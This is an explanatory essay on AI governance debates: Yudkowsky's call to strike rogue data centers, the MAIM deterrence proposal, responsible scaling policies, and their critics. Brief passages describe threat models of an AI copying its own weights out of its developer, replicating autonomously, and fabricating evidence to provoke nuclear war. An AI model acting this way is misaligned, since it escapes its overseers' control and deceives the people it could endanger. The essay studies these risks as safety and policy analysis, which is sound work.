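David Mathers raised a different objection on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that when a prominent member of the community wanted governments to commit to preemptive strikes, even against nuclear powers, people should take seriously the warnings against naive utilitarianism, the habit of doing something that sounds crazy because a quick calculation of expected value makes it look best. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had suffered a scandal in November 2022, when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by one of its largest donors, collapsed amid fraud.

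Another comment in the thread argued that people who know they rate a danger far higher than most experts do should be cautious about extreme action, even after adjusting for the disagreement. But the commenter allowed that Yudkowsky was only advising governments to act, and that this was less dangerous than acting alone because governments would also hear from experts with more typical views.

Others argued about how likely a catastrophe would have to be to justify the proposal. A user called justsaying thought it made sense for someone 99 percent sure of doom, but was "absolutely insane" for someone who put the chance below 20 percent. Bensinger replied that even a 15 percent risk of extinction should make people far more afraid of advanced AI than of nuclear war.

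The same user then asked, more usefully, how likely an American strike on a Chinese data center would be to start a large nuclear war, and how much it would reduce the risk from AI. If the strike raised the chance of such a war by 10 percentage points, and the war would kill half of humanity, the strike would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 5 percentage points to save lives on balance, counting only people alive today. On these figures, someone who puts the whole risk from AI below 5 percent could not approve of the strike.

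At Bensinger's 15 percent, a strike could be worthwhile, but only if it removed at least a third of the risk. Destroying the only large data center still operating after every other country had stopped might do that, but destroying one of hundreds would not. Yudkowsky's argument for force therefore depends on the agreement already covering nearly everyone, and it does not support a strike by one country acting alone while the race continues.

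### The risk of nuclear war

One Forum user responded to the passage with a post that imagined China as the enforcer. In the scenario, Xi Jinping becomes convinced that AI threatens human survival and gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or China will bomb data centers in Silicon Valley. The user put the chance of American compliance below 1 percent. American leaders would suspect a bluff and expect more ultimatums if they gave in. They would probably speed up AI research for military use and hide their data centers. When the six months ran out, China would have to back down or risk a nuclear war, and the danger from AI would be no smaller.

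The post acknowledged that Yudkowsky wanted a coalition to make the threat, but argued that this would not help if the country refusing to join had nuclear weapons. It suggested that a world frightened enough to sign such a treaty could instead cut off a defector's chip supply or internet access, and could spend trillions on alignment research. The risk from AI would then be lower than it is now, which weakens the case for accepting a nuclear risk to reduce it further.

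The author's last worry was that a hostile AI could use deception to start a war between nuclear powers. If governments were prepared to attack over hidden GPU clusters, the AI could fake evidence that Russia had one without building any itself, much as false claims about weapons of mass destruction preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Defenders replied that countries would rarely have to carry out their threats. If the major countries had already agreed, Eth expected smaller ones to shut down their data centers when asked. Another Forum user pointed to two Israeli airstrikes, on an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and on a suspected Syrian nuclear facility in 2007, neither of which led to war. Jason noted that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. The precedents therefore offer some support for using force against a small defector, but almost none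 for using it against Russia, Yudkowsky's example.

In 2026 he used North Korea as his example instead, which he said was believed to have about 50 nuclear bombs. He argued that if it stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, the United States and China should tell it to shut the facility down or they would destroy it with conventional weapons. He doubted that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack that its own government would be unlikely to survive. A joint threat from two much stronger countries is more believable than the ultimatum to the United States in the Forum post, but misjudging North Korea's response could still kill millions of people.

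A LessWrong reader asked Mowshowitz's readers whether they would support bombing an American data center if China and Russia accepted the ban and the United States refused. One answered that other countries would be within their rights to do so once diplomacy had failed, and an American said they would support the bombing even if many people died.

### International law and the Osirak strike

Yudkowsky accepted that most treaties, including those against the spread of nuclear weapons, bind only the countries that sign them. He admitted that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to announce that it would strike a country outside its agreement. He cited the 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent, and he thought that without the attack Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

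A Forum commenter rejected Israel's attack on Osirak as a precedent because it was illegal and no treaty had authorized it. The commenter knew of no treaty that permits force against a non-member unless that country attacks first, and warned that creating one would be incendiary. Even the agreements against nuclear proliferation contain no such promise, the commenter said, although people in the 1940s and 1950s considered preventing proliferation desperately urgent. The commenter still thought Israel was right to attack.

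The two were therefore closer than the exchange suggests. The Osirak strike shows that a state may sometimes attack a facility it fears, and that some people will later approve. It does not show that such an attack is lawful, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned this one. Historians also disagree about whether it delayed Iraq's weapons program, so it may not even be an example of a successful strike.

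Neither of them mentioned that, under international law, the Security Council can authorize force against a country that threatens international peace, whatever treaties that country has signed. A coalition that included all five permanent members could use this power against North Korea, but Russia would veto any resolution against itself, so the proposal has the clearest legal basis where the nuclear risk is lowest.

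### Whether the passage harmed the cause

Some people who shared Yudkowsky's fears thought he had damaged their cause. One Forum user expected the article to fail and to reduce the field's credibility with people who took alignment seriously but still wanted to use AI. About a day later, the user was less sure, because the article had spread much further than expected and Jeff Bezos had started following Yudkowsky on Twitter.

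Another user showed the article to four friends outside the field. One found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but took the experts' concern seriously and favored slowing down drastically. A second also wanted safeguards, but found the piece overwrought and noticed missing steps in the argument. The sample was tiny, and the user said these friends weren't typical TIME readers.

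The article reached the White House within two days. Peter Doocy of Fox News quoted its prediction that "literally everyone on earth will die" to the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, and the room laughed, according to Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling*. He asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. "Your delivery, Peter, it's quite something," she answered, as quoted in Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, reported that Doocy also asked whether the president was as concerned as some of the experts. The room laughed at the prediction of extinction, so leaving the airstrikes out of the article would probably not have prevented the laughter.

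Mowshowitz thought the attention had some value, though the answer reminded him of *Don't Look Up*, a satirical film in which officials shrug off an approaching comet. He separated the proposal from the way Yudkowsky had presented it. He considered it "the only known sane proposal there is" for someone who accepted Yudkowsky's beliefs about the danger. He was less certain of doom and saw other possible ways to survive, but he still supported worldwide limits on large training runs and hoped governments could enforce them without bombing anything.

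Mowshowitz would have kept the article's request for an international ban but left out the two sentences that everyone quoted. He also criticized Yudkowsky for then answering almost every hypothetical question that people put to him on Twitter. Many of the questions were traps, and Mowshowitz considered at least two of the answers both wrong and unwise.

Defenders of the two sentences argued that proposing a ban without saying how to enforce it would invite an obvious objection. One LessWrong commenter thought that without them, the debate would have stalled on why anyone should pass a law they could not enforce, and that nobody else would have dared to answer. Yudkowsky gave a similar reason in 2026, writing that critics would have called him naive about enforcement if he had left them out.

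Concern about extinction still became respectable after the article, and the heads of the three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement two months later. The article may have done more damage to the idea of a worldwide halt and to Yudkowsky's reputation, since people were still arguing about the airstrike passage three years later.

### Sabotage and strikes in *Superintelligence Strategy*

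In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They predicted that countries would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world through superintelligence, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as physical strikes on data centers if necessary. Fear of sabotage would discourage each side from racing ahead. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

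| | TIME article (2023) | *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who would use force | A coalition of states that had agreed to a ban | Any capable state that felt threatened |
| Against whom | A country outside the agreement that builds a large GPU cluster | A rival making a bid for AI dominance, possibly the United States or China |
| Means | Airstrike | Cyberattacks and other sabotage, then physical strikes |
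| Agreement needed first | Yes | No |
| Other AI development | Large training runs stop everywhere | Competition continues |
| Main purpose | To protect a worldwide ban | To deter any country from seizing a decisive lead |

Both proposals would allow an attack on a data center before anyone has used the AI inside it to cause harm, and both rely on announcing the threat in advance so that nobody has to carry it out. The later proposal is riskier in one respect, because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected the great powers to threaten each other, while Yudkowsky wanted them to act together against a defector. To limit the danger, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended that countries agree on the steps of escalation and build data centers far from cities.

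Critics of the 2025 paper mostly treated it as an argument about deterrence, asking whether a country could detect a dangerous project in time and whether its threats would be believable. LessWrong users soon compared it with the TIME article. One, davekasten, thought Yudkowsky could have done better by writing for people who work in national security, instead of writing something closer to a heartfelt plea. Another replied that, at a high enough level of abstraction, Yudkowsky's proposal and the paper's ladder of escalation were not very different.

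The reputations of Schmidt and his co-authors probably account for part of the gentler reception of "Superintelligence Strategy", since Schmidt had advised the US government on AI and defense for years. "Superintelligence Strategy" also described sabotage as something governments would do anyway, whereas Yudkowsky told governments what they should be willing to do. And by 2025 many more officials took powerful AI seriously, so the two texts had different audiences.

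### The attack on Sam Altman's house

The passage came up again in 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Yudkowsky condemned the attack in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* and defended what he had written in TIME. He wanted Altman to be subject to the same laws as everyone else, including a law against building superintelligence, and to fear no violence beyond the enforcement of those laws.

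His account of the attack does not establish what the attacker had read or believed. The attack came three years after the article, and its timing alone is not evidence that the article inspired it. By then, Yudkowsky and many other critics of AI companies had published a great deal else.

Opponents had long claimed that fears of extinction would lead to violence. According to Mowshowitz, the writer Mike Solana argued in 2023 that AI safety advocates would get someone killed. Solana also argued that they could not believe their own warnings, since people who did would already have turned to violence. Yudkowsky answered in 2026 that private violence would not work, even for someone with no moral objection to it. He argued that if Altman or Demis Hassabis disappeared, their companies would replace them, and that if one company closed, others would buy its chips. Stopping one coal plant prevents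 some pollution, he said, but stopping 5 percent of AI research would only slightly delay the same catastrophe.

This argument also explains why he wanted an international ban, which MIRI had by then drafted as a treaty. He thought only force that applied everywhere could prevent the outcome he feared, and only governments could apply it. But the argument might not persuade someone who believed a short delay would save lives, and a commenter guessed that the attacker had believed roughly that.

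Yudkowsky also cited research showing that nonviolent movements succeed more often than violent ones. One reader who had reviewed studies of protests estimated an 80 percent chance that violent protest doesn't work and a 40 percent chance that it backfires. Another objected that researchers would be reluctant to publish the opposite result, and that successful movements tend to play down the violence in their own histories.

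## Responsible scaling: stopping only when tests show danger

On 26 September 2023, when the proposed six-month pause would have been ending, ARC Evals proposed a policy that a company could adopt without waiting for governments or competitors. The company would keep training its models while testing them for dangerous abilities, and stop if it found one that its protections could not handle.

### The five parts of an RSP

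A responsible scaling policy (RSP) ties a developer's scaling and deployment to what its current protections can handle. METR, as ARC Evals is now called, thought a good one should have five parts:

- limits: the specific observations about dangerous capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe, or might
- protections: the safety measures that the developer needs to contain a catastrophe
- evaluation: procedures for catching early warning signs promptly
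- response: a commitment to pause further improvements in capability if a model passes a limit and the developer cannot quickly strengthen its protections
- accountability: ways for outsiders to check and criticize what the developer does, and safeguards against rushed or hidden changes to the policy

The protections depend on the danger. METR gave the example of a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. Its developer would need security strong enough to keep anyone from stealing the weights, because a thief could run the model without restrictions. The developer would also have to prevent users, including its own staff, from getting this kind of help. Until it could do that, it could not deploy the model, even internally. If its security fell short, it would have to guard the weights as well as it could and build no more models with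 that ability until its security was good enough.

METR's other example was a model that could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. Security would matter for this model too, partly because it might copy its own weights out of the company. In the longer run, a developer might also need good evidence that the model was aligned.

### An invented case

Suppose a company worries that the model it is training could help terrorists make biological weapons. It tracks the model's progress in units of effective compute, roughly the compute it would have needed to reach the same capability without any improvement in training methods. Its experts think a model would become seriously useful to terrorists at about 60 units. The company doesn't want to build such a model just to learn whether it is dangerous, so it designs an easier test that a model should begin to pass at about 10 units.

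1. The company publishes its limit and promises to run the test after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It also promises not to train past a positive result until criminal groups are unlikely to be able to steal the weights.
2. The test is negative at 2 units and again at 8, so training continues.
3. At 32 units the test is positive. A security review finds that too many employees can copy the weights.
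4. The company stops training and restricts access to the new model. It goes on selling its older ones.
5. Over five months it moves the weights to isolated machines and hires outside experts to try to steal them. They fail.
6. The company writes down its next limit, designs a test for it, and resumes training.

This pause ended because the experts failed to steal the weights. If they had succeeded, it would have continued into a sixth month and lasted until the company fixed the weakness. The company still needs to place restrictions on users before it can release the finished model.

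### The safety margin and the cost of a late test

The company stopped at 32 units, well short of 60, but its stopping point depended partly on where its tests happened to fall. In the worst case, it would test the model just before the test could detect anything, then train for a full interval before testing again. The table shows how far training could go under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Last negative test | First positive test | Compared with the danger at 60 units |
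|---|---|---|---|
| Test detects the ability at 10 units; fourfold intervals | Just under 10 | Just under 40 | Two-thirds of the way |
| The same test; eightfold intervals | Just under 10 | Just under 80 | A third too far |
| Test detects the ability only at 60 units; fourfold intervals | Just under 60 | Just under 240 | Four times too far |
| Poor prompting delays detection from 10 to 20 units; fourfold intervals | Just under 20 | Just under 80 | A third too far |

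The margin between the test and the danger therefore has to be larger than the interval between tests, and it has to allow for the time testing takes. A training run that reached 40 units in 60 days would reach 60 units on the same chips 30 days later, so a company that kept training while it tested would have a month to get the results.

If a test reveals the danger late, the company already has the dangerous model. It can stop training, but thieves can still steal the weights, and better security may take months or years to build. The company may have to choose between deleting an expensive model and keeping one it cannot protect. If employees or customers have been using the model, some of the harm may already have happened.

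With a very wide margin, the company would keep stopping for models that pose no danger, and METR wanted to avoid these constant false alarms. METR (2024) later suggested that a company with a worrying result should often pause and develop a more thorough test before paying for expensive protections. It also recognized that a company under pressure to resume could design the new test to give the result it wanted.

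A real company would not know the figures of 10 and 60 units. Nobody can measure how much compute separates a test from a danger that no existing model poses, so the company has to judge how large the margin should be.

### Anthropic's policy of September 2023

Anthropic published the first RSP on 19 September, a week before ARC Evals published its general proposal, but ARC Evals had been advising the company. Anthropic (2023) said it had designed its commitments in the spirit of the framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing.

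The policy concerned catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), loosely following the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. A chess program belonged to ASL-1. Anthropic put its own Claude 2 in ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to add much to what a search engine provides.

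A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate by itself. For replication, Anthropic set the threshold at passing half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert about two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. A model also counted as ASL-3 if someone could bring it to that level for less than 1 percent of what its training had cost. This mattered because a thief could cheaply remove a model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

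Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would need security that made theft by non-state attackers unlikely and theft by states expensive. Before deploying one, it would need world-class experts to try, and fail, to get the model's help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expected these requirements to be difficult to meet and thought they might begin to constrain it within a year or two.

The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the next level. In Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement about a policy the British government was promoting, the company called this perhaps the most notable aspect of its RSP. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, as in the invented case, and every three months to catch improvements to finished models. It aimed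 for a sixfold safety margin. What it promised to do after a positive test depended on what it found:

- If the protections for the next level were ready, it would activate them and continue training.
- If they were not ready, it would pause and investigate whether the test had been too sensitive.
- If the test had been too sensitive, it would write a new one and update the policy before continuing.
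- If the model really was close to the next level, it would not resume until it had defined that level and put the required security in place.
- If the model had already passed the level, it would immediately lock down the weights, and senior managers would decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would keep access to existing Claude models during a pause. When Anthropic announced the policy, it described such a pause as temporary, though the policy set no maximum length. It also hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies, creating a "race to the top" in which they competed to solve safety problems. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarized the 2023 promise as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

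Under its policy, Anthropic measured a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems, so it could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing out that a rival already sold one. But it could imagine substantially loosening the policy's restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only after consulting governments, and would make its case public as far as possible.

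METR's model policy was more permissive. A developer could keep scaling if it thought other companies' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Under either version, a company could in some circumstances keep training after test results that would otherwise require it to stop. Anthropic has since revised its policy several times, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a separate appendix on competitors.

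The 2023 policy was most specific about the next generation of models. Anthropic had not defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model. It thought ASL-4 might include AI that could replicate indefinitely in the real world. Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, five trustees meant to represent the public interest. The company would also judge for itself whether a test had been too sensitive, the decision most exposed to commercial pressure.

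### The case for a middle path

ARC Evals originally called RSPs "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry. The two groups could disagree about how dangerous the next models would be and still agree on what to do about a particular test result. If the tests were accurate, development would stop when models were dangerous and otherwise continue.

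A month later, ARC Evals replaced the phrase with a claim of "broad appeal". Some readers had worried that people would see RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate pause if the world could reliably achieve one. ARC Evals had originally written that adopting an RSP should reliably signal that a developer "will in fact" notice when scaling becomes too dangerous. In the new version, adoption should "ideally" signal how likely the developer is to notice.

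That October, Evan Hubinger published a defense of the idea on the 14th, Christiano on the 24th and Holden Karnofsky on the 27th, according to LessWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), an index of posts on the subject.

Hubinger disclosed that he was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy. He had earlier spent three years at MIRI. He argued that RSPs are "pauses done right". Anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, he reasoned, and could ask companies and governments to write that condition into an RSP. People with no such condition want a permanent stop, which he considered unrealistic for now. Companies are more willing to give up possible future profits than current ones, so he expected them to accept strict rules for models that did not exist yet.

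Hubinger hoped that governments would then turn these voluntary rules into law. Early tests would establish whether a model was capable of doing something dangerous. If a model could overpower people, its developer would also have to show that it would not do so, which nobody knew how to do in 2023. He wanted RSPs to openly leave this requirement unspecified until researchers understood the inner workings of models well enough to specify it, and scaling would remain blocked if they never did.

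Hubinger had also written that careful engineering could make capability tests reliable. When a reader objected that people often find new ways to get more out of an existing model, he conceded that his statement had probably been too strong.

His comparison fits how a pause would end better than how it would begin. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted training to stop before anyone had found a dangerous ability, whereas a company with an RSP keeps training until a test finds one. Adding FLI's condition for resuming to an RSP would reproduce the pause only if companies treated their current models as already over the limit.

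Karnofsky did not think RSPs were the best policy imaginable. In *We're Not Ready* he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10 and 90 percent if people developed advanced AI soon and on roughly the current path. His ideal global pause would end once researchers knew how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would begin again before the risk rose above that level. He thought the world might need decades of such pauses and small steps. This resembles an RSP for the whole world, except that it starts with a pause and tolerates far less risk.

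His doubts were about the partial pause that campaigners might actually get. He thought an American law against training runs above the current level would probably be good, even with weak enforcement and no limits on hardware, if it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could bound the risks. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to overturn it. He was not confident in either judgment.

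RSPs appealed to Karnofsky because people could support them without sharing his fears. Some thought the dangers were far-fetched, some expected safety research to keep up, and others cared most about keeping the United States ahead. All of them might agree that certain test results would justify stopping, even if they didn't agree that only those results would. He also thought someone should campaign for a pause, if only to learn how the public would respond. He disclosed that he had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. He later restated the idea for a policy audience in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which would require particular protections once a model reaches a given capability.

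Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, ranked a global, enforced pause that also covered hardware above even very good RSPs, although he thought governments were unlikely to adopt such a pause without much clearer evidence of danger. He was less sure how a pause would affect risk if only the West stopped large training runs and hardware production continued. A partial pause like this could push development to places with weaker rules and lead to faster catch-up growth later, when more hardware would be available. He thought RSPs could provide most of the benefit of the global pause and were acceptable to more people.

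Christiano estimated that very good responsible scaling policies (RSPs), implemented effectively, might cut the risk by a factor of ten. A reader found this wild, and guessed that even a strong international treaty would lower the chance of catastrophe only from about 60 to 50 percent. In the comments on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano replied that he was assuming international coordination to regulate AI, so his estimate was not for one company's voluntary policy. He also expected good RSPs to require a very long pause if alignment proved extremely difficult.

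Christiano thought the chance that Anthropic's ASL-3 trigger would come before an irreversible catastrophe was well over 90 percent. He also called the tests extremely rough, and wanted outside audits and independent oversight of changes to the policy. A commenter who had helped draft Anthropic's testing method said they would welcome arguments that fourfold intervals were too wide. If the true margin is sixfold, those intervals are narrow enough, as the table above shows, but a test that detected the danger only slightly late would use up the difference between the interval and the margin.

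Christiano's post disclosed no ties to AI companies. He had worked at OpenAI and was one of the first trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as independent. ARC Evals had advised Anthropic on its policy and tested models for both Anthropic and OpenAI. So all four advocates had some connection to Anthropic, the only company with an RSP at the time. Their arguments may still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four unconnected people would be.

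### When one company's finding stops several

In the invented case, a rival could have been training a similar model with equally poor security. The company's RSP would not have required the rival to stop, or even required the company to warn it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, published a proposal for this situation on 30 September 2023.

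Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that when tests find a sufficiently dangerous capability in one developer's model, the other developers should learn of it and pause too. All of them would stop developing and deploying similar models, restrict access to those already on sale, and stop publishing related research. The developer of the dangerous model would contain it, work out why it failed the tests, and add protections. Developers would resume only after meeting a safety standard, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

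Alaga and Schuett described four ways to organize such a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, hire the same auditor, or obey a law that required them to pause. Alaga and Schuett thought the law should come eventually, but considered the shared auditor especially promising in the meantime. The auditor could apply the same tests to every developer and pass on warnings without the companies talking to each other. In their view, only ARC Evals seemed able to do the job in 2023.

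| Policy | What starts a stop | Who stops | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | An agreement or government order, without a test | Every laboratory training above GPT-4's level | Nobody has to, since the agreed period runs out |
| RSP | The developer's own test | That developer | The developer, under its published conditions |
| Coordinated pausing | A positive test at any participating developer | All participants with similar models | The developers, an auditor or a regulator |
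| Regulation based on tests | A test result that the law treats as dangerous | Whichever developers the law covers | The regulator |

Coordinated pausing would keep competitors from overtaking a company that stopped. It would also give each company a reason to care about its competitors' safety and to share what it learned, since a test that found danger in a competitor's model could halt its own work. But a developer that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, and a leader might trigger one dishonestly to hold the others back. Alaga and Schuett left open which models would count as similar, which would determine how many companies had to stop.

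Antitrust law was the most immediate obstacle. Alaga and Schuett warned that American courts might not accept public safety as a defense. They suggested that each company make its own commitment without discussing it with the others, and that auditors or regulators pass on the warnings. Even under a lawful contract, a company could decide to pay the penalty and keep training. A responsible scaling policy (RSP) avoids the antitrust problem because each company makes its promise alone, but competitors then have no contract to enforce if the company changes its mind.

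## Critics of responsible scaling and what companies did from 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, Christiano, Hubinger and Karnofsky defended responsible scaling policies (RSPs) against critics who also feared a catastrophe from AI. These critics thought a company could follow an RSP faithfully and still endanger everyone. Companies have since adopted, used and rewritten their policies, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training, so readers can now compare much of what each side predicted with what happened.

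### An acceptable level of risk

Siméon Campos had worked on AI standards for European and international bodies and spent several months studying safety rules in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), he argued that RSPs skip the first step of ordinary risk management, which is to decide what probability and severity of harm are acceptable. The people running a project must then show that its risk stays below that level, and if they don't know the risk, they have failed to show this. An RSP sets no such level, so a company carries on as long as its tests are negative.

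One of Campos's examples came from Anthropic's policy, in which the company called a model at its third safety level, ASL-3, "unlikely" to be able to persist in the real world by copying itself. He asked whether that meant 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. He doubted that Anthropic's staff could show the chance was below 1 in 1,000 and found the two higher figures alarming. By comparison, American regulators require a nuclear reactor design's theoretical chance of core damage to be no more than 1 in 10,000 a year.

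He also questioned an example limit that ARC Evals had proposed for biological weapons. A model would reach the limit if it made most people with a life sciences degree about as capable of developing such weapons as specialists with doctorates. Campos asked whether it would be fine if the model did this for only 10 percent of them. He thought nobody could answer that without a stated level of acceptable risk.

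Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers to estimate the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and their answers were above 1 percent and as high as 5 percent. These figures are weak evidence because he asked his own contacts and didn't report how many. Experience hasn't refuted them, though. Anthropic has protected its most capable models under ASL-3 since May 2025, and even someone who put the risk at 5 percent a year would have expected humanity to survive this long.

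A reader who defended the Future of Life Institute's letter raised a related objection in a comment on Hubinger's post, *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). The reader wrote that the letter's pause was meant to last until someone had positively shown that the risk was gone, whereas an RSP presumes that the right protections will eventually be ready. The reader thought it possible, and perhaps already true, that nobody would know how to make the next generation of models safe.

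Christiano shared part of this view. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he wrote that in an ideal world the safest action would be to pause immediately until people were better prepared. But he thought the risk in 2023 was low enough for a company to continue if it had a good plan for detecting and responding to greater danger. He added that governments sharing his view of the risk would already require extra protections before anyone trained a larger model, or limit how fast training compute could grow. Such rules would often cause temporary pauses.

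One commenter found Campos's post frustrating because it spent so long showing that RSPs were insufficient, which the commenter already accepted. The commenter cared more about whether adopting RSPs now would make stricter laws easier to pass later, and expected many chances to pass them as AI's economic importance grew. Campos thought there would be much less time. He asked for evidence that any industry had substantially strengthened a weak first version of its safety rules within five years. He wrote that aviation had taken decades to do so, one crash after another. Karnofsky replied that he regarded the existing policies as first versions, and that a company can revise its policy faster than an industry can revise a standard.

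### The word "responsible"

Campos thought the name "responsible scaling" implied that the company would scale, and so presupposed the result of a safety test no one had run yet. He proposed "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead. He also wanted each policy to begin with a warning that its authors could not show it was sufficient and did not recommend it as law. The reader who defended the pause letter suggested "controlled scaling" or "safety-first scaling".

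Christiano had similar doubts. He wrote that even if excellent RSPs cut the risk tenfold, a great deal would remain, and people could reasonably complain that a private company causing a 1 percent risk of extinction was not being responsible. He conceded that the name might be wrong, but saw some value in making companies defend the claim that their scaling was responsible. Anthropic kept the name, while OpenAI called its policy a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind chose Frontier Safety Framework.

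### Companies as their own judges

Campos criticized the exception that ARC Evals had suggested for a company worried about less careful competitors. He called it the "white knight clause" and thought it destroyed the commitment, because no company considers itself the villain. He wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would say they had to stay at the frontier to solve alignment, while Meta and Mistral would say they were preventing a concentration of power. A company using the exception would have to justify itself to the authorities, but he doubted this would deter it, since a white knight would be needed only if the authorities had failed to act.

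The defender of the pause letter added that a company that stops "until" it believes its models are safe still faces the competitive pressure that made it scale. That pressure makes the company less likely to start a pause and more likely to end one early. Another reader told Christiano that companies would lobby governments to adopt the companies' own framework in place of established risk management, which would make the public feel safer without making them any safer.

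Christiano himself thought voluntary action was not enough and the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. He said he would have serious reservations about RSPs if he thought they made regulation harder. Hubinger admitted he was very worried that his plan could fail at any stage. Too few companies might adopt RSPs, those that did might commit to the wrong things, or governments might never make the commitments mandatory. He wanted public pressure at each stage.

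Hubinger was less accommodating toward critics of Anthropic's own promise to pause. In the comments on *We're Not Ready*, the policy researcher Akash Wasil complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, for how long, or what would let it continue. Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and called the complaint lazy. A third reader thought only one of the passages Hubinger quoted contained a specific condition, while the others seemed to leave the decision to experts. People returned to this exchange in 2026.

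### Private beliefs and public positions

Connor Leahy, who had signed the pause letter, accused many supporters of RSPs of dishonesty. *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, 2023) claimed that too many people in AI safety privately thought a sane world would stop all progress toward AGI, but publicly asked only for what seemed feasible, for fear of not being taken seriously. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, arguing that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is a lie whatever the intention.

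The critics also thought it did harm. When they asked politicians and others for a halt, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed and that there was an acceptable way to continue scaling. They said Dario Amodei had used Anthropic's RSP to present a moratorium as an extreme position. They called Christiano "the loudest silence". They thought anyone who favored stopping could easily prove them wrong by saying so in writing.

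A reader pointed out that Christiano had published his views on a pause that same day, and Karnofsky followed three days later. Both preferred a well-enforced global pause to the policy they were promoting, so Leahy and Alfour were right that leading supporters of RSPs wanted more than they were campaigning for. But someone can advocate a second-best policy without deceiving anyone. The most popular reply compared this to wanting a minimum wage of $20 an hour and campaigning for $15, which is dishonest only if the campaigner denies wanting $20. Another reader asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy and the laboratories believed in a halt at all, and worried that critics would treat real disagreement as dishonesty.

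The accusation was more plausible when aimed at company leaders. One commenter recalled the Senate hearing of May 2023, where a senator asked Sam Altman about his earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Altman talked about jobs. After another witness objected that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". The same commenter noted that Amodei had implied on a podcast that the chance of disaster was between 10 and 25 percent but had not told the Senate this.

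### From one policy to many

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its own in May 2024. That month, governments meeting in Seoul announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which 16 companies had signed. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each company promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable and to publish a policy before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep a risk below its threshold.

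On paper, 16 companies had accepted the principle of a conditional pause. They had also agreed to state a level of intolerable risk, which was close to what Campos had asked for. But each company would choose its own thresholds, nobody would enforce them, and the companies that went on to publish policies mostly defined thresholds by what a model could do rather than by the probability of harm. By March 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published policies, fewer than had signed in Seoul.

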